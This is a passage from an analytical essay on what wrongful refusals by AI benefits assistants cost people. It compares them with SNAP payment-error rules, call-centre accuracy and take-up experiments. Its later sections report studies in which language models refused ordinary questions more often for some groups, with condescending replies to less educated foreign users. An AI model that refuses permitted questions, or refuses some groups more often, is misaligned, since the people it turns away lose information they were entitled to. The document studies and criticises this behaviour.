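The agency's own monitoring produced very different results. Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) reports that agents gave accurate information 92% of the time, based on reviews of more than 100,000 recorded calls a year. The type of question may explain much of the difference. The auditors also found high accuracy on calls about people's own accounts, where an agent can read the answer off a screen, but poor accuracy on general questions, which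 require an agent to know or look up the rule.

The agency also had a chatbot, Charlie, which followed fixed rules instead of generating text. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reported that the audit found it correct about a third of the time. The audit asked it only six tax questions and it got two right, according to the Conservative Party of Canada, which was attacking the government over the audit. The agency has since moved towards generative AI. Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes a plan to extend a newer chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November 2025.

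Access improved after the audit. CP24's *No, the CRA will ‘never’ answer 100% of your calls, administrator says* (2025) reported in December that the share of unique calls answered had risen from 35% to more than 70%. This measure leaves out how long people waited, as the Government of Canada's *Service Improvement Request* points out, so a caller who gets through after an hour counts as answered.

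These figures give a rough value for a referral. Suppose an assistant refuses a general question about benefits and the user phones the agency. She has a 35% chance of getting through and, if she does, a 56% chance of an accurate answer, so her overall chance of getting one is about 20%. If the chance of getting through were 70%, the overall chance would rise to 39%. For a question about individual taxes, it would be 12% even with that better access. The calculation assumes that accuracy has not changed since the audit and that people with general questions get through as often as everyone else.

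Someone whom the assistant refuses and sends to this phone line may therefore get a wrong answer from a person. The auditors heard far more wrong answers than right ones to general tax questions. Official phone lines elsewhere may be much more accurate, but a deployer should test its own line before assuming that a referral is safe.

### What small obstacles do to take-up

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. Several experiments have measured how it changes when an obstacle gets slightly bigger or smaller.

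The best-known study concerns the earned income tax credit, an American payment to low-paid workers through the tax system. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) reports an experiment, run with the US tax authority, on letters to 35,050 people who appeared to be eligible. They had left $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each, despite an earlier reminder. The second letter was randomly varied. About 14% of people claimed after a letter much like the first, and about 23% after a simpler version with a shorter worksheet. Making the size of the payment more prominent also increased claims, but attempts to reduce stigma or fear of an audit did not.

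Page layout and a few extra questions thus changed whether people claimed hundreds of dollars. An assistant's refusal removes information altogether, which could matter more. But someone who asks a question is probably more determined than someone who ignored a letter. More than three quarters of the people who got the simpler letter still did not claim, so motivation or attention must have been a problem for many of them.

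Research on SNAP interviews is closer to the case of the woman who missed her call, because its subjects had already applied. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) studied people in San Francisco who had to renew their benefits. The county assigned interview dates effectively at random, so people with late dates were similar to those with early ones, except that they had less time to reschedule a missed interview. The latest dates reduced successful renewals by about a fifth compared with the earliest. Daw and colleagues note that some of the people who failed to renew were eligible.

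The harm a refusal does depends partly on when the person asks. If the woman asks on the third day after applying, she has nearly four weeks to find the answer elsewhere. If she asks on day 28, a refusal and a busy phone line may be enough to end her application.

Giannella and colleagues, in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, ran an experiment with about 65,000 SNAP applicants in Los Angeles, where around 30% of denials were procedural before the study. Letting some applicants phone for their interview when it suited them, instead of waiting for a caseworker's call, raised approvals by six percentage points and long-term participation by more than two. In a smaller experiment in Boulder County, Colorado, which Daw and colleagues also summarize, people who got text messages about flexible interviews were 10% more likely to complete one than people who got reminders by post.

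Missouri also let applicants phone when they chose, and the result was a disaster. The difference was presumably that Missouri lacked the capacity to answer the calls. Inviting people to call helps when someone answers, and the same is true when an assistant refers them elsewhere.

The Los Angeles results also suggest that some losses are temporary. Flexible interviews raised approvals about three times as much as they raised long-term participation. Some applicants without flexible interviews probably reapplied and got in later, and some of the extra people approved probably left the programme. Those who got in later still missed the payments in between, which may be a month or more of food money.

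### From a refusal to a loss

The loss from a wrongful refusal is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened after a good answer:

loss per refusal = (*g*ᵣ − *g*ₐ) × *V* + time + distress

Here *g*ᵣ is the share of people who miss out on the benefit after a refusal, *g*ₐ is the share who would miss out even with a good answer, and *V* is the value of the payments they miss. We subtract *g*ₐ because some people don't finish an application even with perfect information.

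Suppose that 100 people ask how to rebook a missed interview and the assistant refuses them all. The numbers are invented:

- 90 of them phone the agency.
- 50 of those get through and rebook before the deadline.
- 5 others manage it by going to an office.
- The other 45 lose their applications.

Even with a good answer, 25 would have lost their applications, so the refusals account for 20 of the losses. If each of those 20 people goes without $200 a month for three months before successfully reapplying, *V* is $600 and the average loss per refusal is 0.20 × $600 = $120. The 90 callers would also spend a total of 75 hours on the phone, at the 50 minutes per call that the Canadian auditors recorded.

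If the phone line improves so that 68 of the 90 callers rebook in time, only 27 people lose their applications, two more than with a good answer. The average loss falls to $12, even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed. A deployer that wants to reduce the losses from refusals may achieve more by hiring extra phone staff than by spending months on its guardrails.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses are distributed. In the first version of the example, 20 people lose $600 each and most of the others lose an hour or so, so a survey of refused users might mostly record mild annoyance.

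Some of the quantities in this chain have good evidence behind them, and others are close to guesses.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | How solid it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused users who try another channel | None in the studies above | A guess |
| Chance that the other channel answers | Call records in Missouri and Canada | Measured, but it changes from month to month |
| Chance that its answer is right | Test calls by the Auditor General of Canada | Measured on 167 calls to one agency |
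| Effect of an obstacle on receiving the benefit | Experiments on letters and interviews | Well measured, though not for refused questions |
| Value of the missed payments | Benefit rates | Known per month, but the length of the gap is uncertain |
| Time spent | Waiting times and test calls | Measured for phone calls only |
| Distress | Interviews and surveys about stigma | Described more than measured |

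The first row is the weakest, and a deployer could improve it cheaply by asking a sample of refused users a week later whether they found the answer, where, and how long it took. People who gave up on the whole process might be less likely to reply, so the survey would probably understate the loss.

Distress is harder to quantify, and adding it to a sum of money requires judging what it is worth. But leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero. Andrew Dallas, a third plaintiff in the Missouri case, had epilepsy, and stress could trigger his seizures. Over three days he called the department's information line about ten times without getting the help he needed.

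### A trial that would measure the loss

None of the experiments on letters and interviews involved a refusal by an AI system, and Jo and colleagues did not track whether their participants received benefits. A direct test would assign people at random to different responses from an assistant and then check official records to see who got paid.

A benefits agency could test how refusals affect people by randomizing borderline cases, where the assistant has drafted an answer and the agency does not know whether showing it does more good than harm. Refusing to tell people how to rebook an interview, just to see how many go hungry, would be unethical. In the trial, one group would see the draft with its sources, a second would get the usual refusal and telephone number, and a third would get the refusal and a call back from a caseworker within one working day. Drafts on urgent matters such as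 homelessness would go straight to staff and stay out of the trial.

The agency would need consent to link each conversation to a claim, so the trial would suit an assistant that people use while signed in. The main outcome would be whether the person was receiving the benefit after three months. A second check after a year would separate delays from lasting losses. The researchers would also record phone calls, hours spent, stress, and any wrong payments that resulted from a bad draft. They would have to count everyone they assigned, including people who closed the chat at once, because those people may have given up.

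Such a trial would have to be large. For the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the 5% significance level), a common approximation is

people per group = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the share who would normally receive the benefit and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. If *p* is 50%, detecting a difference of six percentage points, as in the Los Angeles approvals, takes about 1,100 people per group. Detecting two points takes 10,000. If an assistant left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, as in the GOV.UK Chat pilots, and each person asked one question, it would need about 250,000 users to fill three groups of 10,000, even if every unanswered question were suitable for the trial.

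An agency whose guardrail gives each draft answer a risk score could learn something about how refusals affect people without assigning anyone at random. It could compare people whose drafts scored just below the cut-off, and who therefore saw them, with people whose drafts scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the refusal, much like San Francisco's applicants with early and late interview dates. The comparison would only apply to borderline answers, but those are the ones a change in the cut-off would affect.

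## What happens when only one kind of error is counted

Benefit offices faced a similar trade-off long before they had AI assistants. An office can deny a benefit to someone entitled to it (a rejection error) or grant one to someone who is not (an award error). Stricter checks usually reduce award errors and increase rejection errors, much as a stricter guardrail blocks more harmful answers but also blocks more good ones. The US federal government has now tied billions of dollars in food assistance to an error measure that leaves out wrongful denials.

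### Why strict checks put eligible people off

Kleven and Kopczuk (2008), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, present an economic model of how strict a benefit office should be. They count three errors:

- Eligible people do not apply (incomplete take-up).
- Eligible people apply and the office rejects them.
- Ineligible people apply and the office accepts them.

Economists usually study take-up separately from mistakes in deciding claims. Kleven and Kopczuk treat incomplete take-up as a kind of rejection error, because the government chose the rules and forms that kept people away. They point out that surveys often can't distinguish non-applicants from rejected applicants, since they record only that an eligible person is not getting the benefit.

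In the model, each person has a true level of need or earning power, *a*, which the office cannot observe directly. It tests applicants and gets an estimate:

estimate = *a* + *ε* ÷ *α*

Here *ε* is random error and *α* is the rigour of the test. The office pays the benefit if the estimate falls below a cut-off. Rigour can mean the number of interviews and documents it asks for. Averaging four independent pieces of evidence instead of relying on one halves the typical error, so *α* doubles. But every extra document costs the applicant time and money. Someone who is indifferent to risk will apply only if

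chance of approval > cost of applying ÷ value of the benefit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is worth $300 and the office pays it to anyone whose estimated income is below $1,500 a month. A light check costs each applicant $60 in time and trouble, so people apply if their chance of approval is above 20%. A strict check halves the office's error but costs each applicant $240, so people apply only if their chance is above 80%. If the errors follow a bell curve, three people would face these odds:

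| Person | True income | Typical error of light check | Chance of approval, light check | Chance of approval, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, steady wages | $1,400 | $200 | 69% | 84% |
| Eligible, irregular shifts | $1,400 | $400 | 60% | 69% |
| Not eligible, steady wages | $1,600 | $200 | 31% | 16% |

An eligible person with steady wages, an eligible shift worker and an ineligible person all apply under the light check. Under the strict check, only the person with steady wages applies. The office has deterred the ineligible person, as it intended, and judges the remaining applicant more accurately. It has also deterred the eligible shift worker, even though her chance of approval would have been better than under the light check. Because she never applied, the office's records contain no rejection.

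The lightest check is not necessarily the best. Kleven and Kopczuk start from the point where every eligible person finds it only just worthwhile to apply, and show that a slightly stricter check can increase the number of eligible people who get the benefit. It deters the few who are hardest to assess but correctly approves more of the rest. Beyond some point, the lost applicants outweigh the gain in accuracy. Because the budget is fixed, each wrong award also uses money that could have gone to someone eligible. In many cases, even under the best programme the government can afford, some eligible people don't apply, some are wrongly rejected, and some ineligible people get the benefit.

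The model probably understates the case for lighter checks. Its government wants to reach as many eligible people as possible but ignores the hours and stress that the checks impose on them, which Kleven and Kopczuk say is closer to how politicians discuss poverty. The model also assumes that people know their own chances, but many people who are eligible for food assistance wrongly believe they do not qualify. Still, the model shows why an office has to count all three errors to find the right level of strictness. If the office counted only wrong awards, tightening the checks would always seem to help.

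### The SNAP payment error rate

SNAP has a measure of accuracy called the payment error rate. Each state reviews a random sample of the households it pays, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks some of them. Then

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments, which include everything paid to ineligible households. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that pays out $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, not the 4% it would get by subtracting the underpayments. In fiscal 2026, reviewers ignore errors of $58 a month or less if the household is eligible.

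*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) points out that the formula has an odd side effect: it penalises underpaying an enrolled household more heavily than overpaying it by the same amount. If a state's only household should get $300 and the state pays $200, its error rate is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%. If the state pays $400, the error is the same size but the rate is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. A state can also lower its rate slightly by overpaying eligible households by up to $58, because errors that small don't count but the extra money increases total payments.

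USDA (2026) announced in June that the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. In *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) split this into 9.28% overpaid and 1.33% underpaid (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called the rates proof that state accountability was "severely lacking". Bergh and Rosenbaum reply that most overpayments go to households that qualify for SNAP but get the wrong amount, and that the causes are overwhelmingly honest mistakes. Some errors don't involve a wrong amount. FRAC describes a correctly decided case that reviewers counted as an error because a landlord's form lacked a phone number.

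The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. A law signed in July 2025 changes that from fiscal 2028, which starts on October 1, 2027. Each state's share of the cost will depend on its payment error rate:

| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

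For the first year, a state can use its rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026, whichever is better. States with rates of about 13.33% or more get a delay of one or two years. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that, based on 2025 rates, 35 states would pay a total of roughly $9 billion in the first year, including about $1.9 billion from California.

The delay produces a perverse result for New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year. The state may now owe about $100 million, but it would have owed nothing in the first year if its rate had stayed above 13.33%.

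### Wrongful denials

A household that the state wrongly turns away receives no payment, so it adds nothing to the payment errors or the total payments used to calculate the rate. Corinth agrees, and *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from the state agencies' association, APHSA, lists application denials among the things the rate does not measure. In a second article, FRAC (2026) argues that a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero. Strictly, the rate would be undefined because the state would have paid nothing, but it would have no payment errors to report.

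USDA measures mistakes in denials with a separate case and procedural error rate. Reviewers sample cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended benefits and check for any error in the decision or in how the state handled it. The national rate was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). States ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

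FRAC's second article interprets this as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly turned away, which is a mistake. A late letter or a missing sentence in a notice also counts as an error, even if the denial was right. The federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, tell reviewers to report procedural problems regardless of whether the decision was valid. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the rate for fiscal 2023:

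| Problem | Share of reviewed cases |
|---|---|
| Any error | 44.5% |
| Inaccurate decision | 17% |
| Inaccurate notice to the household | 18% |
| Unclear notice | 15% |
| Decision carried out late | 13% |

One case can have several problems, so the rows overlap. The 17% is the closest of these figures to a wrongful denial rate, but it is a share of denials and other negative decisions, not of eligible people. Suppose 1,000 eligible and 200 ineligible households apply to a state, which wrongly denies 40 of the eligible households and correctly denies all 200 ineligible ones. Then 40 of its 240 denials (17%) are wrong, but it has turned away only 4% of eligible applicants.

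The rate can also be too low. FRAC's second article says that if an applicant can't reach anyone to do the required interview, the state can deny the application for the missed interview and record the denial as valid. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, cites research finding that one in three applicants is denied for not completing the process. Missouri's case and procedural error rate was 22.22% in fiscal 2024, the sixth lowest of any state, even though a court ruled that year that its denials for missed interviews were unlawful. Neither rate includes eligible people who never apply.

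The two rates have very different consequences. A state whose case and procedural error rate is above the national average has to submit an improvement plan, but its share of benefit costs does not change. USDA used to pay bonuses to states that did well on measures including this one, but Congress abolished them in 2018.

### Which households lower the rate

It may seem that a state could always improve its payment error rate by enrolling fewer people. Corinth shows that this is wrong. If a state's payment error rate is *R*, and a new household has an expected error of *e* dollars on a benefit of *b* dollars, enrolling it lowers the rate only when

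*e* ÷ *b* < *R*

Adding a household whose error share is below a state's average lowers that average. Suppose a state has an error rate of 10% and two eligible people each apply for $200 a month. One is a retired woman on a fixed pension, so the expected error is only $4, or 2% of her benefit, and enrolling her lowers the state's rate. The other is a waiter whose hours change every week, so the expected error is $40, or 20%. Enrolling him raises the rate, although he has just as much right to the benefit.

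The formula therefore encourages states to enroll eligible people whose circumstances are easy to verify and discourages them from enrolling the rest. FRAC's first article reports that people with fixed incomes rarely lead to payment errors, while those whose earnings or household members change carry a much higher risk. The latter resemble the shift worker in the earlier example, whom the strict check deterred. A state under pressure to reduce payment errors has a reason to add paperwork, and it could lose people like her because they have the most trouble with it.

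A state can also invest in getting the hard cases right, which would reduce *e* and make these households safe to enroll. Corinth argues that some very poor people who are not enrolled would be good candidates for enrollment because they clearly qualify for large benefits. But he accepts that a state may turn eligible people away if the risk of error is high enough. He also notes a separate incentive that applies to everyone, because once a state pays 15% of benefit costs, each $200 benefit costs it $30, however accurate the payment is.

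### Why the number of recipients fell

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and the decline has continued. Blake (2026) reports in *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* that an estimated 5.7 million fewer people were getting SNAP in August 2026 than in July 2025, a fall of nearly 14%. The August total of 35.9 million was the lowest in 17 years.

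Bergh and Rosenbaum work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the left-leaning research group that produced this estimate. They blame the new cost shares for much of the harm. They say states are demanding more documents and more frequent renewals to reduce payment errors, and eligible people are losing food assistance because they cannot keep up. As evidence, they note that participation has fallen further than the Congressional Budget Office projected, and that children, whom the law's cuts did not directly target, are among those losing benefits.

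Their strongest example is Arizona. The state laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, then sharply increased its demands for documents after the law passed. Some applicants said they needed a signed statement from someone who could confirm that nobody else lived in their home. Others could not get through on the phone for the interview. The number of Arizonans on SNAP fell by more than half in ten months. Arizona has since relaxed its rule on proving who lives in a household. According to Blake, the number was 43% below its July 2025 level by October 2026, so some people may have returned.

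The federal government disputes that any single policy explains the national decline. *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom* (Castro, 2026) reports that a USDA spokesperson said eligible families still receive the benefit and several states saw declines well before the law. Besides introducing cost shares, the law extended work requirements to people aged up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, and it removed some immigrants' eligibility. These changes reduce the number of recipients even if the state makes no mistakes. They can also affect children, because when a parent loses benefits, the whole household receives less.

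Corinth, an economist at the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, tested whether the cost shares explain the decline. He compared states, because the law's first years give some more reason than others to cut payment errors. States with error rates between 6% and 13.33% can save money in two separate years by improving. States below 6% already avoid paying in the first year, so they have less to gain. States above 13.33% gain most by staying there, because that delays their bill. If the incentive were driving the decline, the middle group should have lost the most recipients.

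| Payment error rate in fiscal 2024 | Incentive to cut errors | Average change in households on SNAP, June 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% (8 states) | Weaker | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% (33 states) | Strong | −10.3%, or −9.0% without Arizona |
| Above 13.33% (9 states and Washington, D.C.) | None, or the reverse | −7.2% |

The middle group lost slightly more, but the differences were not statistically significant, and leaving out Arizona almost eliminated the gap between the middle group and the states below 6%. When Corinth gave large states more weight, the states with the least reason to cut errors had, if anything, the biggest declines. Florida, one of these states, had an error rate of 15.13% in fiscal 2024 and lost 21% of its households.

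These results count against the claim that the cost shares are the main cause, but they do not rule it out. Corinth calls them descriptive and notes that his method cannot detect an effect common to all states. There is good reason to suspect such an effect, since every state will face the cost shares permanently from fiscal 2030. During the period he studied, no state could be certain which group it would be in, because USDA did not publish the fiscal 2025 rates until June 2026.

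Chance also affects which group a state falls into. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) calculate in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* that the margin of error on a typical state's rate is about 2.2 percentage points either way, while the cost-share bands between 6% and 10% are only 2 points wide. A state at 5.5% therefore has almost as much reason to worry as one at 6.5%, which would make Corinth's groups behave more alike than he assumed.

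Arizona offers the clearest support for the advocates, because it set an explicit goal of getting below 6% and increased its paperwork to do so. Even there, Corinth cautions that other changes may have contributed. For the country as a whole, nobody has yet separated the effect of the cost shares from the effects of the work requirements, the immigration rules and the decline already under way.

### Using AI to reduce payment errors

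States can reduce payment errors without turning people away if they catch mistakes before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a system in which a language model compares an applicant's documents with what the caseworker entered. It might flag, for example, wages on a payslip that differ from those in the case record. Staff then check each possible mistake.

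Many states already use statistical models to choose which cases to review. In the simulation, relying on these risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with the AI's warnings. The AI's performance was assumed rather than measured: it caught 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and 80% of its warnings were right. The system could not find income that an applicant never mentioned.

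The simulation used public data on eligible households that were already receiving SNAP, so it contained no wrongful denials. A state that chose and adjusted its AI tools using the same data could get very good at correcting payments without learning whether its denials were correct. The state could run a similar check on denials before sending the letters, but the cost shares give it no financial reason to.

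### Unfulfilled eligibility in Britain

The SNAP rate is a single figure, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions publishes three estimates: overpayments, underpayments and "unfulfilled eligibility". The last is money that people on a benefit could have received if the department had held the right information about them. For example, a disabled claimant whose condition has worsened may qualify for a higher payment but not have reported the change.

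Publishing the figure for unfulfilled eligibility separately reveals a loss that neither the claimant nor the department may have noticed, since the department paid the correct amount for the circumstances it had on record. A British official who looked only at overpayments would see a reason for more checks, while unfulfilled eligibility is a reason to explain the rules better and ask people about changes in their circumstances. But the figure covers only people who already receive a benefit, so it leaves out those who never claimed and those whose claim the department wrongly rejected.

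### The same arithmetic in an AI assistant

An assistant's accuracy on answered questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given. Like the payment error rate, it leaves out everyone turned away. Corinth's inequality therefore applies to it too. Answering a question improves the assistant's accuracy only if the risk of a wrong answer is below its current error rate.

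Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 legitimate questions, 800 easy and 200 hard. It has a 2% risk of getting each easy question wrong and a 30% risk of getting each hard one wrong. If it answers everything, on average it gets 784 easy questions and 140 hard ones right, an accuracy of 92.4%. If the deployer then tells it to refuse the hard questions, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises to 98%, but 140 people who would have got a correct answer get none.

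The deployer could lower the error rate further by refusing some of the easy questions too. Suppose 400 of the easy questions carry a 1% risk of error and the other 400 carry a 3% risk. When the assistant answered everything, its error rate was 7.6%, so answering a question with a 3% risk lowered the rate. Once it refuses the hard questions, its error rate is 2%, and answering the same question raises it.

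| Questions the assistant answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 924 | 76 | 0 | 92.4% |
| The 800 easy ones | 784 | 16 | 200 | 98% |
| Only the 400 easiest | 396 | 4 | 600 | 99% |

A deployer that cared only about accuracy would keep finding it worthwhile to refuse more questions, until its assistant answered only the safest ones. It would also have little reason to improve the answers to hard questions, because refusing them takes less work and raises accuracy more.

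Refusing the 200 hard questions prevents 60 wrong answers but loses 140 correct ones, so whether it is a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The accuracy figure cannot settle this, because refusing raises it by the same amount whether the wrong answers are trivial or disastrous. Accuracy would also rise if the assistant became better at answering hard questions, which would help everyone. Suppose better documents cut the risk of a wrong answer on those questions from 30% to 5%. The assistant could then answer all 1,000 questions and get 974 right, 50 more than before. Its accuracy would be 97.4%, slightly lower than if it refused the hard questions, even though answering them would give 190 more people a correct answer.

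### Where the comparison with benefits fails

The main difference between overpaying SNAP benefits and giving wrong advice is who the error harms. When a state pays someone who is not entitled to SNAP, taxpayers bear the cost and the household gains, at least at first. When an assistant gives wrong advice, it usually harms the person who asked. Refusing uncertain questions is therefore easier to defend than denying benefits to people whose claims are hard to verify, because a refusal may protect the person who asked, while a state cannot claim to protect a family by wrongly denying them food assistance.

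The difference is not absolute. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that SNAP households usually have to repay money they should not have received, even if the state made the mistake. An award error can therefore leave someone in debt if they have already spent the overpayment on food. Wrong advice can also cost public money, for example if an assistant tells ineligible people to apply and the office then pays some of them.

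The limited-budget argument for screening also applies poorly to AI assistants. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, each wrong award leaves less money for eligible people, which is an important reason to screen applicants. An assistant can answer one person's question without leaving fewer answers for others. A deployer may want to limit running costs, but it has much less reason to ration answers than a benefits office does to ration payments.

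Deployers also face weaker pressure than the states. No law makes them pay a share of benefit costs if their assistant's accuracy falls below a threshold, although an embarrassing mistake reported in the press can hurt them politically. Corinth could not find a clear difference between states with strong and weak incentives, even though billions of dollars were at stake, so it would be wrong to assume that deployers refuse questions to raise their scores. A deployer can lose correct answers unintentionally by adopting the settings that score best on accuracy.

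## Who is refused and who gives up

An assistant's refusals can hurt some groups more than others even if it treats every question alike, because some people find the answer elsewhere within minutes while others give up. An assistant may also refuse some groups more often, which widens the gap.

### Equal refusal rates, unequal losses

Suppose 1,000 native English speakers and 1,000 recent immigrants ask a benefits assistant how to rebook a missed interview. It refuses 5% of each group, a total of 100 people. Each of them would have kept a $600 benefit if the assistant had answered.

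Of the 50 native speakers, 40 find the answer on the website or by phone and 10 lose the benefit. The immigrants have more trouble with the recorded menu and the official English, so 15 of them find the answer and 35 lose the benefit. The native speakers lose $6,000 in total and the immigrants lose $21,000, although the refusal rates are identical. In general,

average loss per person asking = *r* × (1 − *q*) × *V*

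where *r* is the refusal rate, *q* is the share of refused people who recover, and *V* is the value of what the others lose.

Because the terms multiply, a gap in refusals makes a gap in recovery worse. If the assistant refused immigrants three times as often, it would refuse 150 of them, and 105 would lose the benefit. Their losses would be more than ten times those of the native speakers, even before accounting for how much more $600 matters to a poorer family.

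The deployer could equalise the losses by refusing only about 1.4% of the immigrants, but it may be easier to put interpreters on the phone line.

### Refusals that depend on who asks

The best-known evidence that models refuse some users more often than others comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024). They gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, and varied the user's education, country of origin and fluency in English. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

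| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.90 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused less educated foreigners about three times as often as users with no biography. Neither trait had this effect alone, so an evaluator who tested only less educated Americans and highly educated foreigners would have missed it. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap in refusals, though both were less accurate for some of the less educated users.

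Claude could have answered many of the questions it refused, because it answered them for other users. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It refused to tell another which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Among the Claude responses they checked, the researchers also found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

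Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but they tested models from 2023 and 2024. The biographies were also caricatures. The less educated foreigner was a Russian villager called Alexei who wrote, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Few people introduce themselves to a benefits assistant like this, but an assistant that remembers past conversations or reads a claimant's file could have the same details anyway.

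Later studies of related questions suggest that gaps in refusal are smaller in newer models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas based on race, religion, gender and disability. When the models rated how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. Black, white, transgender and Muslim personas led to the most refusals overall, but the model and task mattered more, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. Newer models did not always refuse less, since Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. The study is only indirect evidence of how models treat users, because the models had to adopt the personas themselves.

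*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals for any identity group when the questions were not sensitive. Language also seems to matter less than it did, at least for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) compared refusals in nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused six of about 400 questions in Swahili (1.5%), eight in Zulu (2%) and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In criminal law, however, some small models' refusal rates varied widely between English, French and German.

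Even when a model answers everyone, it may answer some people less well. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but they gave substantially worse replies to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent ones. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that a model hedged more with users whose profiles suggested low status, and a judge rated its advice to high-status users as slightly more helpful, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A vague reply can leave a claimant without an answer, so a deployer that counts only open refusals could miss much of the inequality.

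### Stating an identity and sounding like it

Most people reveal something about themselves through how they write rather than by stating their race or nationality. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond differently to dialect than to a stated identity. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. In others, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

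Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When the user wrote in African American English without stating his race, the difference almost disappeared. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models sensitive to explicit labels such as "Black" but largely not to dialect.

A simpler explanation may be that the prompts were incomplete. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence, only 38 were flat refusals. The other 1,705 were mostly evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt", which is an understandable response to a fragment like "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The table shows how these evasions were distributed.

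| How the user wrote | Evasive replies, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 630 |
| Said he was white or Singaporean (two versions combined) | 848 |
| African American English, no introduction | 116 |
| Standard American English, no introduction | 95 for this version |
| Singaporean English, no introduction | 16 |

The combined row covers about 4,400 replies, so those two versions averaged 424 evasions each. Any introduction therefore made Gemma much more likely to evade, perhaps because the model treated the message as the start of a conversation. The three introductions were identical except for race, so race made a further difference. Writing in African American English rather than standard English made little difference.

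The experiment stopped after Gemma's first reply. In a real service, the user could respond to Gemma's question and might then get an answer, but a Black user who mentioned his race would more often have to explain himself twice, and some people would leave instead of explaining again.

### Refusals that depend on whom the question mentions

A model may also respond differently depending on who a question is about, regardless of who is asking. An adviser born in Britain could be refused when asking about an Iranian client's housing but get an answer to the same question about a French client. To detect this, an evaluator has to keep the user the same and change the person in the question, because testing with different user profiles would not reveal it.

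In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates asking for hateful or demeaning text and inserted the names of 41 groups. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused most often when the targets were Mexican, Jewish or Muslim people, and generally when they were transgender people. The models refused least often for targets such as Americans, Canadians, men and Taoists. GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender.

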